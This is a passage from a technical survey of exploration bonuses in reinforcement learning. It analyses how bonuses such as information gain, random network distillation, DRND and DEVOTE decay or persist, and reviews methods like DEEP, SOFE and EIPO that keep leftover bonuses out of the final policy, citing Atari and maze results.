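- The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere.
- The agent's prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one.
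- Enough data can distinguish the true model from any clearly different one, with a chance of error that falls exponentially.

A theorem Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 then implies that the agent's beliefs concentrate on the truth. Caron and colleagues conclude in Proposition 3.1 that the information gained from one more transition goes to zero in probability, meaning that the chance of it exceeding any fixed positive amount goes to zero. It follows that the values converge to those of the original task (Corollary 3.2).

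The proof of the proposition has a gap. Its last step subtracts the entropy of complete certainty from itself and gets zero. This subtraction is undefined for continuous quantities, such as the coin's bias, because their entropy under complete certainty is minus infinity. The conclusion holds in the coin example, where the expected gain can be calculated directly, but a general proof needs a more careful argument.

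Proposition 3.3 gives a rate of decay. It assumes that the agent represents its beliefs with a Gaussian process, a standard way of assigning probabilities to whole functions. After n transitions, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and action combined, and α measures how smooth the true function is. With d = 2 and α = 2, a million transitions reduce the bonus to about 1% of its starting scale. One of Caron and colleagues' later tests uses a simulated four-legged robot with 27 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions. With d = 35 and the same α, a million transitions would only halve the bonus.

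These figures are probably pessimistic. The formula describes how fast the agent's beliefs approach the truth, and information gain can fall faster. In the coin example, the typical error in the estimated bias falls as 1/√n, while the expected information gain falls as 1/n. The formula also assumes that the agent does not choose its data to learn efficiently. Still, a bonus that provably goes to zero may remain large throughout a realistic training run.

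### Testing the bonus in Mountain Car and mazes

Caron and colleagues compared bonuses in two noisy versions of Mountain Car. The noise was equally large everywhere in the first version. In the second, it was larger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley, a case the proof does not cover. When the agent acted at random, expected information gain approached zero in both versions, while prediction error and predictive entropy (the total uncertainty about the next observation) levelled off well above zero.

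They then gave agents 1,000 steps to reach the top of the hill. Agents that used their learned model to plan up to 100 steps ahead succeeded in this many of 20 runs:

| Bonus | Equal noise | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 8 |

Agents that received the same bonuses but did not plan never reached the top within this limit. In a separate set of mazes, planning without a bonus also helped little, but combining the two led to a large improvement.

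### What an ensemble loses

The agents in these Mountain Car tests used an ensemble to approximate the information gain, because exact Bayesian beliefs are impractical to compute for large neural networks. A Gaussian process gives exact beliefs under its assumptions, but the computation needed to train it grows with the cube of the number of observations. In an ensemble, each network represents one possible model, and the formula for expected information gain measures how much their predictions disagree.

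The convergence proof requires beliefs that never rule out the truth and that concentrate on it as data arrives. A handful of networks trained by gradient descent may not satisfy either condition, so the proof does not automatically apply to them. The size of the ensemble also limits the bonus, because the disagreement among M equally weighted networks cannot exceed log₂ M bits. Caron and colleagues used 5 to 10 networks, so the maximum was between 2.3 and 3.3 bits, even in states where the agent had far more to learn.

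In their direct comparison, on a chain of 50 states with a large reward at the far end, planning agents with Gaussian processes did only slightly better than those with ensembles. Both did better than agents using ICM without planning. Uncertainty is easy to estimate in a 50-state chain, however, so the result is weak evidence about how these methods would compare on images or text.

### Subtracting the noise

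AMA's bonus can be written as

squared error − λ × estimated noise.

If λ is 1 and the noise estimate is correct, only the model error remains, and the bonus fades. If λ is 0.9, a fair coin still yields a bonus of 0.025 per flip forever. If the noise estimate is too high, the agent receives a lasting penalty instead.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) introduces a deliberate penalty for noise. Its bonus rewards reducible uncertainty and subtracts

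λ log(1 + excess noise/σ₀²),

where σ₀² sets how much noise is small enough to ignore. The excess is the estimated noise minus a multiple of the reducible uncertainty that the agent could soon reach, or zero if this is negative. An agent can therefore cross a noisy corridor without penalty if there is enough to learn on the other side.

Once the agent has learned everything it can, the reward for reducible uncertainty is gone but the penalty for noise remains. With λ = 1 and excess noise equal to σ₀², the penalty is about 0.69 per step. This can change which policy is best, since the agent may avoid a route to the task reward if it passes through a noisy area.

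*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent with a bonus based on learned relationships between states over time visited every state in a 256-by-256 grid containing noisy televisions, so the noise did not trap it. Coverage does not show how long the agent spent at the televisions or whether its bonus there faded.

### What the bonus measures

A bonus can persist without a neural network. An agent that counts exact images while watching random patterns on a television almost never sees the same image twice, so it keeps earning the full 1/√n bonus. If it counts its positions in the room instead, the bonus for a position falls to 0.01 after 10,000 visits.

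The same contrast exists among bonuses that use networks. A forward model's squared error includes irreducible noise, so this bonus persists even if the network is perfect. Disagreement, learning progress and information gain exclude that noise in principle, so they fade if the networks learn well enough. Whether a bonus fades therefore depends on what it measures, with the separate risk that a network will estimate that quantity badly.

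*Curiosity-Critic* observes that if a bonus decays equally in every visited cell, whether or not the cell is learnable, the agent keeps spending substantial time in noisy cells throughout training. A bonus based on position counts has this weakness because it is the same for the hundredth visit to a television as for the hundredth visit to a puzzle that the agent has nearly solved.

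## Random network distillation and uneven decay

Random network distillation (RND) removes irreducible noise from the prediction problem. Given the state the agent has just reached, a trained network predicts the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and the prediction error is the bonus. With enough training, this error can fall to zero in every state, but it falls faster in some states than in others and can rise again.

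### The algorithm

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the method in the same year as their noisy-television experiments. The fixed network is called the target, f, and the trained one the predictor, f̂. Each turns an observation into a list of numbers, and the bonus for reaching state s′ is

‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. On Atari games, the standard version works like this:

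1. Before training, the agent acts at random for a short time, and the algorithm records the mean and standard deviation of each input.
2. The agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game. The algorithm normalises each observation by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and limiting the result to between −5 and 5.
3. Both networks process the normalised observation. The squared difference between their outputs is the raw bonus, which the algorithm divides by a running measure of spread.
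4. The algorithm updates the policy with PPO, a standard learning method, and trains the predictor on a random quarter of the same observations.
5. The agent collects a new batch, and the predictor trains only on that.

Normalising observations matters more in random network distillation than usual because the target network is fixed and cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. Without normalisation, the target might give nearly the same output for every state, and the error in predicting that output would be a poor measure of novelty.

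The agent also learns separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, and adds them together to train its policy. The two estimates can use different discount factors and treat the end of a game differently. The task estimate counts rewards only until "game over", while the bonus estimate continues into the next game. An agent that dies while trying to reach a new room therefore doesn't lose all its future bonus. Continuing the bonus across games also removes the incentive, described earlier, to prolong an episode just to collect a uniform leftover bonus.

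The separate estimates mattered less than Burda and colleagues expected. When both rewards stopped at the end of the game, two estimates did no better than one. The policy still maximises the sum of the two rewards, so a leftover bonus can still affect it even with separate estimates.

### What a fixed target removes

A forward model has to predict a coin flip before it happens, so its average squared error never falls below 0.25. RND's predictor receives the result as its input. The target has one fixed output for 0 and another for 1, and once the predictor has learned both, the bonus is zero. A television with a limited number of channels loses its bonus in the same way. But if the screen shows random patterns that never repeat, each one is a new input, and the bonus fades only if learning to match the target's output on old patterns also reduces the error on new ones.

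Burda and colleagues tested the difference by changing only what the predictor had to predict. Their comparison agent predicted the target's output for the next observation from the current observation and action. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, so the agent could not predict which room it would be in next when it was near a doorway. Its average final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND.

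### The error as a measure of uncertainty

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020) gives RND a theoretical basis. It proves that the kind of prediction error RND uses never underestimates the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian learner and converges to zero as data accumulates.

The reason it doesn't underestimate is the same squared-error formula that explained the noise floor. Suppose that the target is a random draw from a known collection of functions, and that the agent has seen its outputs at the visited states. Many functions in the collection may fit those outputs. At some other state, let m be their average output and v their variance. If the predictor outputs p there, its expected squared error is

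v + (p − m)².

The second term cannot be negative, so the expected error is at least v.

This holds on average over random targets. A single target may happen to match the predictor in a place the agent has never visited, but using many outputs reduces that risk. The variance v also describes uncertainty about a random function, not about the task. The two uncertainties match if the random function and the task function have the same Gaussian process prior, because in a Gaussian process the remaining uncertainty depends on where the data is, not on the values observed there. The error also converges to zero only if training fits the target.

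At a state the agent has visited, v is zero, because one observation of a deterministic target reveals its output exactly. Any bonus left there comes from the second term, which measures how much training remains. The rate at which the RND bonus declines over repeated visits therefore depends on how quickly the predictor learns, and the theory doesn't imply that the bonus follows 1/√n.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies the connection for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, how much training on one input changes the output for another is fixed from the start, so the whole course of training can be solved. Real networks only approximate this, but the simplified case helps show how decay becomes uneven.

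### Limited capacity

Burda and colleagues point out that a designer can choose a target that the predictor can represent. If the predictor is too simple to do so, the bonus stays above zero in some states even without noise. Suppose a state is a single number, −1, 0 or 1, the target outputs its square, and the predictor can only fit a straight line. If the agent visits the three states equally often, the best line is flat at 2/3. The bonus, which is the squared prediction error, then stays at about 0.44 for the middle state and 0.11 for the other two, however long training lasts.

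Choosing a large enough predictor removes this floor in principle, but gradient descent still has to find the right weights.

### Different learning speeds

In an infinitely wide predictor network, the error for each independent pattern in the data shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If the predictor learns one state ten times as fast as another, and training on either has no effect on the other, their bonuses decay unevenly even when the agent visits both equally often. When the bonus for the faster state has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the bonus for the slower state is still at 63%.

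The designer also controls how fast the bonus decays overall. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 1,024, they trained the predictor on only about 3% of the observations. This kept the bonus falling at the same rate per update, so the policy had time to reach new areas before the bonus there disappeared. But the same fall in the bonus then took about 32 times as many visits. Converting an RND bonus into a visit count therefore requires knowing how the predictor was trained.

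### Similar states and forgotten states

Training on one state usually changes the predictor's output for others. This lets RND give a low bonus to a slightly different view of a familiar room, but it can also remove the bonus from a place the agent has never visited.

The size of the effect can be calculated for two states, A and B, in an idealised Gaussian process. Let k measure their similarity, from 0 for unrelated states to 1 for identical ones, and let both start with an expected bonus of 1. Learning A perfectly leaves B with an expected bonus of 1 − k². With k = 0.5, B keeps 75% of its bonus. With k = 0.9, it keeps only 19%, even though the agent has never visited B. The low bonus is correct if similar images mean similar things to learn, but wrong if the images differ in one important detail, such as whether a key is present.

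A perfect optimiser could find the target's weights and remove the bonus everywhere, even in unvisited states. Burda and colleagues raised this objection and tested it on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mainly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as it saw more examples, so training on zeros alone had not taught it to copy the target everywhere. The test shows that ordinary training can leave a useful bonus for new images, but not that it does so for every important difference in a game.

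The same interaction between states causes forgetting. Suppose the predictor has learned A, with k = 0.5, and then trains only on B until B's bonus is also zero. Correcting its output for B also changes its output for A, so A's expected bonus rises from zero to about 0.19 even though A's visit count has not changed. Training on both states together would bring both bonuses to zero.

RND's bonus for a familiar state can rise again because its predictor trains only on the latest batch. This can usefully lead the agent back to a neglected state, as the ln t term does in UCB1. But UCB1's bonus rises according to a known formula, while the rise in RND depends on which other states the predictor has been learning and how much they resemble the old one.

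### Unequal bonuses before training

Before training, two random networks may disagree more on some states than on others. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, call this initial bonus inconsistency. They call it final bonus inconsistency when the bonus after training no longer reflects how often each state appeared in the data.

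Their method, Distributional RND (DRND), has N fixed random targets instead of one. Each time a state appears, the algorithm picks one of the targets at random, and the predictor trains on its output. The best prediction after n visits is the average of the n outputs picked so far. The bonus is a weighted sum of two parts:

- The averaged-target error is the squared difference between the predictor and the mean of all N targets. It corresponds to the ordinary RND bonus.
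- The count estimate measures how far the average of the sampled outputs still varies, and converts this into an estimate of 1/√n.

For a single output, let μ be the mean of the targets and σ² their variance. The average of n random picks, f, has variance σ²/n, so the expected value of f² is μ² + σ²/n. Rearranging gives

expected value of (f² − μ²)/σ² = 1/n.

DRND takes the square root of this quantity. If there are two equally likely targets, +1 and −1, then μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and the method becomes the coin-flipping count described earlier.

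A nonzero μ makes the count estimate less reliable. With targets of 1 and 3, for example, μ = 2 and σ² = 1. After one visit, the estimate of 1/n is either −3 or 5. These average to the correct value of 1, but −3 has no real square root. After 100 visits, the typical error is about 0.4, while 1/n is only 0.01. The variance of the estimate goes to zero, as Yang and colleagues state, but the error grows relative to 1/n. Averaging over many outputs reduces the error, as does a mean close to zero.

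Yang and colleagues also analyse the starting bonus for linear networks whose weights have variance s². For an input x, the expected averaged-target error is

(1 + 1/N)s²‖x‖².

Inputs with larger values therefore start with larger bonuses. Going from one target to ten reduces the bonuses of any two states by 45%, so the difference between them also falls by 45%, but their ratio stays the same. Dividing by the spread of the bonus, as RND does, would cancel the reduction, so this result doesn't explain why DRND's bonuses should be more even in relative terms.

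Yang and colleagues nevertheless measured a large difference. They tested both methods on 100 random datasets with known visit counts, using KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

| Average distance | RND | DRND |
|---|---|---|
| From equal bonuses, before training | 0.0377 | 0.0070 |
| From bonuses proportional to 1/√n, after training | 0.0946 | 0.0476 |

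Results varied considerably between datasets, with a reported spread of about 0.04 for both methods after training. In a separate comparison of DRND's components, the final distance was 0.0703 for the averaged-target error, 0.0396 for the count estimate, and 0.0524 for the combined bonus. The averaged-target error fell much faster during training and ended up about 100 times smaller than the count estimate. Most of the improvement after training therefore comes from estimating counts rather than from making the copying error follow them.

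DRND also reached higher final scores than RND in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture, averaged over five runs. These results don't show how much of the gain came from more even starting bonuses and how much from slower decay.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) takes a related approach, drawing the target's output from a normal distribution each time. Its analysis of how the bonus converges assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. According to the paper, this may not hold for similar states, because a neural network sets the distributions' parameters. The assumption leaves out the interactions between states that cause much of RND's uneven decay.

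### Dividing the bonus by its own spread

The size of the raw RND error varies between games and during training. To keep it on a consistent scale, Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, which are discounted sums of bonuses. This makes it easier to use one bonus weight for many games, but it can also undo the bonus's decay.

Suppose the distracting state from the earlier two-state example gives a raw bonus of 0.5, the divisor is 1, and the task state gives a reward of 0.1 per step. As the predictor learns, all the raw errors fall tenfold. With a fixed divisor, the bonus would drop to 0.05 and the agent would switch to the task. If the divisor immediately fell to 0.1 as well, the bonus would still be 0.5 and the agent would stay in the distracting state.

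How quickly this happens depends on how long old data affects the divisor. The RND paper's pseudocode updates the statistics with each new bonus but does not specify how much weight old data keeps. A routine called *reward scaling*, based on OpenAI's code for another algorithm, counts all the samples so far and combines the mean and variance of each new batch with the old ones. In such a lifetime average, old data loses influence slowly and never drops out. The table shows the effect on the example, assuming that the spread of the returns changes but their average does not.

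| Time since the fall, relative to training before it | Divisor | Normalised bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the fall | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Equally long | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 9 times as long | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 99 times as long | 0.14 | 0.35 |

At first the agent leaves the distracting state for the task, as it should. But the divisor keeps shrinking, and after about three times as much training as before the fall, the bonus for that state is above 0.1 again. The agent then has a reason to return, although nothing about the state has changed.

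A change in the average return can delay this, because a lifetime variance counts the difference between old and new averages as spread. If the returns originally averaged ten times their standard deviation, the divisor after an equally long period would be about 4.6 instead of 0.71, and the bonus would be only 0.01. The normalised bonus can therefore fall faster than the raw error for a while before it recovers.

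Normalising by a lifetime average offsets less of a sudden fall in the raw bonus, but it can still cancel most of a long, slow decline. If the raw bonus's spread falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of batches, then after a million batches the raw bonus is 0.001 of its starting value, while the normalised bonus is still about 0.26.

Normalisation can also inflate the bonus for new states. If the divisor has fallen to 0.01, a new state with a raw error of 1 gets a bonus of 100. The original RND agents did not limit the bonus. PyTorch's current RND implementation limits the normalised bonus to 5 by default.

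### Montezuma's Revenge in 2018

Burda and colleagues reported that RND was, to their knowledge, the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their agents trained on about two billion frames.

| Agent or player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dynamics-based bonus | 400 |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
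| Best earlier result in the comparison | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND | 8,152 |

The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run visited all 24, completed the level once and scored 17,500. Results varied a lot between runs, partly because an early choice, such as going left or right from the first room, affected the rest of the run. CleanRL's *ppo rnd*, a later reimplementation, scored 7,100 in a single run, roughly consistent with the original result.

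The bonus was useful even without the task reward, and the agent found 21 rooms in one such run. It sometimes scored well because picking up keys and opening doors led to new places, but not consistently, because it had no incentive to repeat these actions once they had become familiar.

RND was less successful where exploration required a long-term plan. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys instead of using them on easier-to-reach doors that give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, and the agent saved them only rarely, by chance.

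Burda and colleagues also noticed that agents often repeated dangerous actions after collecting all the task reward they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly. The researchers suggested that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep their bonus higher than that of safe ones.

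Forgetting and reward normalisation could have had the same effect, and no measurement distinguishes between these explanations. The bonus did not have to be large once the agent knew of no action that led to more task reward. Because the bonus value continues after "game over", the agent also loses less of its expected future bonus by dying.

### DEVOTE

DEVOTE, a method from September 2026, gives the designer more control over how learning in one place affects the bonus elsewhere. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, replace the single target with a collection of fixed random functions, g. A trained network, the corrector c, learns to cancel them in the places the agent visits. For a state s, action a and random function number z, the novelty signal is

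|c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z)|.

With a single random function, this would be the size of an RND copying error whose target is −g. DEVOTE averages it over several functions, each built from random cosine waves instead of an ordinary random network. The length scale, ℓ, sets how quickly the functions vary from one place to another.

In the ideal case, the uncertainty left after one exact observation is 1 − k² times its starting value. With a length scale of ℓ, that is 22% at a distance of ℓ/2, 63% at ℓ, and 98% at 2ℓ. A designer who knows how far apart two meaningfully different states are can choose ℓ to match. In a small regression test, an ensemble of ten networks and a model with ordinary random networks both lost their uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. The version with cosine waves stayed uncertain there, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

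DEVOTE then trains another network to estimate how much novelty the agent can reach later from each state and action. Training this network separately from the task value keeps differences between the random functions from adding noise to the task reward. The agent chooses actions with a high combined task value, immediate novelty and reachable novelty.

Networks trained on novelty must keep adapting because novelty keeps changing. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that in a U-shaped maze, more and more neurons became almost inactive during training and the agent eventually stopped exploring. To counter this, they used soft resets, which periodically move a network's weights part of the way towards new random values. Stronger resets improved exploration in this maze. The resets apply only to the exploration policy and the network that estimates reachable novelty. The corrector is not reset,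 so familiar states do not look new again.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared methods in three environments without task reward, with five runs each:

| Environment | Size | Steps | DEVOTE compared with the other methods | Most important parts of DEVOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea | 2,500 states, 2 actions | 500,000 | Matched the best | Separate novelty training helped, cosine waves mattered less |
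| Spiral maze | 2 state and 2 action dimensions | 5 million | Explored the most | Soft resets |
| Cheetah robot | 17 state and 6 action dimensions | 5 million | Explored the most | Cosine waves and separate novelty training |

RND did better than an agent without a bonus in DeepSea and with the cheetah, but failed in the spiral maze. Soft resets were the most important part of DEVOTE in that maze, so the RND agent might have failed because its policy could no longer adapt to the bonus, even if the bonus was useful.

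DEVOTE also earned the highest return in two tasks that combined frequent reward with a hard-to-find goal. One task was to guide a four-legged robot around a wall, and the other was to pick up an object and move it to a target. Each ran for 40 million steps. In both, following the frequent reward alone led to a mediocre strategy, and DEVOTE found the goal earlier than the other methods.

Unlike RND, DEVOTE normalises the task value and leaves the novelty signal unscaled, so a tenfold fall in novelty is still a tenfold fall when the agent weighs it against the task. Diaz-Bone and colleagues expect the exploration policy to converge to the task policy once the agent has identified the best behaviour, but they neither prove this nor guarantee that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. Their experiments use compact descriptions of the state, such as positions and joint angles, where distance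 is a reasonable measure of similarity. Distance can be less reliable for images, because two almost identical frames can differ in whether the agent has the key.

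## Keeping a leftover bonus out of the final policy

An exploration bonus can keep affecting the policy after it stops being useful. It may stay above zero, as a forward model's prediction error does when outcomes are random, or it may fade as intended while the agent's value estimates still include past bonuses. Several methods try to keep these effects out of the final policy, but they require more computation, reduce exploration or add settings to tune.

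### Old bonuses in value estimates

Many agents learn by estimating the value of each action, meaning the total discounted reward likely to follow it. Q-learning, a standard method, moves each estimate part of the way towards a target:

task reward + β × bonus + γ × highest estimated value in the next state

Suppose each update moves an action's estimated value a tenth of the way to its target, and that value consists entirely of a bonus that has just dropped to zero. After 22 updates, about 10% of the old value remains. If the agent learns only from new experience, it has to take the action again for each update, so unlearning the bonus requires extra visits. The last term of the target also passes the old bonus back to the states that lead to the action, and those estimates have to fall too. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* warns that agents may therefore explore too much and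 get stuck moving between neighbouring states.

A replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience, makes this worse because its transitions usually keep their original bonuses, as Whitney and colleagues observed. After 10,000 visits to a state, a 1/√n bonus has fallen to 0.01, but the average over all the stored visits is about 0.02. A 1/n bonus has fallen to 0.0001, but the stored average is about 0.001, ten times the current value. The faster decay leaves a smaller absolute error but a larger one relative to the current bonus.

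DEEP (Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies), a method from Whitney and colleagues, recalculates the bonus from current counts whenever it uses a stored transition. This corrects the rewards, but the value estimates take longer to adjust.

### A reward that changes during learning

Even an up-to-date bonus is hard to learn from because it keeps changing. Suppose an agent is at a junction between two corridors, each with a bonus of 1/√n after n visits. The better choice is the corridor it has visited less, which can change after every visit. If the agent observes only that it is at the junction, no fixed rule can always pick the better corridor, so the learning algorithm has to keep revising the policy and may lag behind the changing bonus. Whitney and colleagues describe agents that find the most novel state and stay there for a whole episode because their policy does not adapt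 until the episode is over.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* proposes adding the visit counts to the agent's input. The agent can then learn to take the corridor with the lower count, a rule that stays correct throughout training. The method, SOFE, works with other bonuses if the agent can observe the numbers that determine the bonus and each new transition is enough to update them. For example, E3B rewards observations whose learned features differ from those seen earlier in the episode, and SOFE gives the agent the matrix that summarises those earlier features.

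Adding visit counts to the agent's input, as SOFE does, creates many more possible inputs. A maze with 100 squares needs 100 extra numbers, and the same combination of counts may never recur. SOFE relies on neural networks generalising across these inputs more easily than they adapt to a changing reward. The method would be impractical for RND, because the current bonus depends on all the weights of the trained predictor, which would have to be added to the input.

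In one maze, the agent needed 75 coordinated actions to reach the only reward. Averaged over six runs, PPO, A2C and a version of PPO with memory came close to the best possible score only when their input included the visit counts. In a harder set of mazes with new layouts and graphics in each episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only when combined with SOFE.

The paper also compared SOFE with DeRL, a method that trains separate policies for exploration and the task. Both were tested on DeepSea, a sparse-reward environment that gets harder as it gets larger. The table shows average scores, and a perfect score is close to 1.

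| Learning algorithm and method | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with DeRL | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| DQN with SOFE | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| A2C with DeRL | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A2C with SOFE | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| PPO with DeRL | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| PPO with SOFE | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that SOFE does better in the harder versions, but this is consistently true only with DQN. Even with DQN, the standard deviation at size 30 was 0.33, nearly as large as the average score.

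SOFE makes the combined reward easier to maximise but doesn't remove the bonus. If a persistent bonus is large enough to change which policy is best, an agent that observes the counts may become better at pursuing the bonus.

### Why the shaping guarantee does not apply

Some extra rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this is true of any reward with the form

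γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to each state. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. In a task that never ends, all policies that start in the same state receive the same total bonus, as long as the potential is bounded. In an episodic task, the potential must also be zero at the end of each episode.

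Ordinary novelty bonuses do not have this form, because they are meant to reward some routes more than others. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* points this out for E3B and for NovelD, which rewards moves from familiar states to less familiar ones. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary novelty bonuses.

In an episodic task, a designer can get a similar guarantee by making the agent pay back its bonuses at the end of the episode. If the repayment brings the discounted total to exactly zero, the bonuses cannot affect how policies rank. This requires that:

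- every episode ends
- the repayment applies however the episode ends
- the agent's input includes the amount owed, since otherwise the repayment looks like random noise

The penalty needed to cancel the bonuses can be large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on each of the first 99 steps adds up to 9.9, but cancelling its discounted value on the hundredth step takes a penalty of about 17. A perfect planner would also have no reason to pursue the bonus, because its discounted total, including the penalty, is zero on every route. The bonus can influence only an agent that has not yet learned to expect the penalty.

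### Lowering the bonus weight

A simpler remedy is to reduce β during training. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, multiply it by 1 − κ after each episode, so that after k episodes

β = β₀(1 − κ)ᵏ.

The Atari tests used β₀ = 0.1 and κ = 0.00001. At that rate, the weight is still about 90% of its starting value after 10,000 episodes and takes about 230,000 episodes to fall to 10%.

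Reducing the bonus weight β to zero works even for a persistent bonus, as long as the bonus is bounded, because the weighted differences between states' bonuses then shrink to zero. The speed is hard to choose because the agent may stop exploring before it finds the task reward if β falls too quickly, and the bonus keeps distorting the policy if β falls too slowly. Changing β also doesn't update combined rewards that the agent has already stored, so the agent will keep learning from rewards computed with the old weight.

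In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested RND on 61 Atari games with a schedule that decreased the bonus weight linearly. It did better than a constant weight but worse than a method that adjusted the weight separately for each game. In Carnival, for example, the adaptive method increased the weight late in training, which a decreasing schedule cannot do, and the score jumped.

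### Separate values and policies

The agent can also learn about the two rewards separately. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* estimates one value for the task reward, Q, and another for the bonus, U. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q + κU,

where κ is now the weight on exploration. Suppose one action has Q = 5 and U = 1, and another has Q = 4 and U = 4. With κ = 0.5, the totals are 5.5 and 6, so the agent chooses the second action. Setting κ to zero makes it choose the first immediately, with no need to relearn anything.

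Setting κ to zero doesn't remove every effect of exploration. The paper defines Q as the expected task reward from continuing with the current policy, including its exploratory parts. The agent now chooses its next action for the task alone, but its Q estimates still reflect some later exploration. They need further learning before they are accurate for an agent that has stopped exploring.

DEEP goes further by training two policies on the same data, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. While collecting data, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the product of the two policies' probabilities. If there are two actions, and the task policy gives one of them a 1% chance while the exploration policy gives it 90%, the agent chooses it about 8% of the time. The agent therefore explores mainly among actions that already look useful for the task, which saves effort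 but could delay the discovery of something better. After training, only the task policy acts.

In the 40-by-40 grid described earlier, DEEP learned the task as quickly as an agent without a bonus and explored much more than the standard bonus agent. Whitney and colleagues report that on continuous control tasks, DEEP did not reduce performance when rewards were frequent and needed several times less data when rewards were sparse.

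This approach needs a learning algorithm that can train one policy on data collected by another. The task policy is free of the bonus, but it can still be wrong about actions the agent rarely tried.

Chen and colleagues tested an adaptation of DeRL that kept the exploring policy close to the task policy. On games where RND beat an agent without a bonus, the adaptation's average score was 1.54 times that of ordinary PPO, compared with 384 times for standard RND. The interval for RND ran from 86 to 757, so a few games with very low PPO scores probably account for most of this difference. Staying close to a task policy that had not yet found any reward may also have limited exploration, though the experiment didn't test this.

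### Adjusting the weight by task performance

Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), changes the bonus's weight according to how well the agent does the task. In principle, it looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that achieve the best possible task return, so the bonus would only decide between policies that are equally good at the task.

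The best possible task return is unknown, however, so EIPO compares two policies that it trains together. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, while the mixed policy learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus.

This is equivalent to giving the bonus a weight of 1/(1 + α). Raising α from 1 to 4, for example, lowers that weight from 0.5 to 0.2. Training works like this:

1. The task policy plays, and EIPO uses the data to improve the mixed policy until progress stops.
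2. EIPO estimates which policy earns more task reward. If the mixed policy earns less, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls.
3. The mixed policy plays, and EIPO uses the data to improve the task policy until progress stops. The cycle then repeats.

In a small test, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each step at a location near the top of a map. In every episode, dots appeared in random places along a corridor at the bottom, which kept the RND bonus there from fading. The dots distracted the standard RND agent, and it did worse than an agent without a bonus. EIPO did better than both, averaged over five runs. Its α fell at first, giving exploration more weight, and rose once the agent had found the reward.

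On the 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that one method would outscore another, using at least five runs per game.

| Comparison | Probability that the first method scores higher |
|---|---|
| RND against no bonus | 0.49 |
| EIPO against no bonus | 0.65 |
| EIPO against RND with a falling weight | 0.59 |

EIPO's advantage is fairly consistent, but these probabilities do not show how large the differences in score were. The method also cannot guarantee the best policy for the task. If neither of its policies has found a distant reward, comparing them cannot reveal that the reward exists.

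EIPO also adds complexity. Its two policies have to stay similar so that each can learn from the other's data, and because they share part of a network, the training has to prevent updates to one from damaging the other. The gains were less consistent when ICM's curiosity bonus replaced RND. Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting value of α and the size of its adjustments may depend on the bonus.

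### Bonuses that are meant to last

A bonus can also disappear too early. Yuan and colleagues argue that if the bonus vanishes as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, the agent may miss later opportunities to learn. An episodic bonus avoids this by resetting every episode. If the agent receives 1 for its first visit to each square in an episode, a walk through 50 different squares earns 50 in both the first episode and the millionth.

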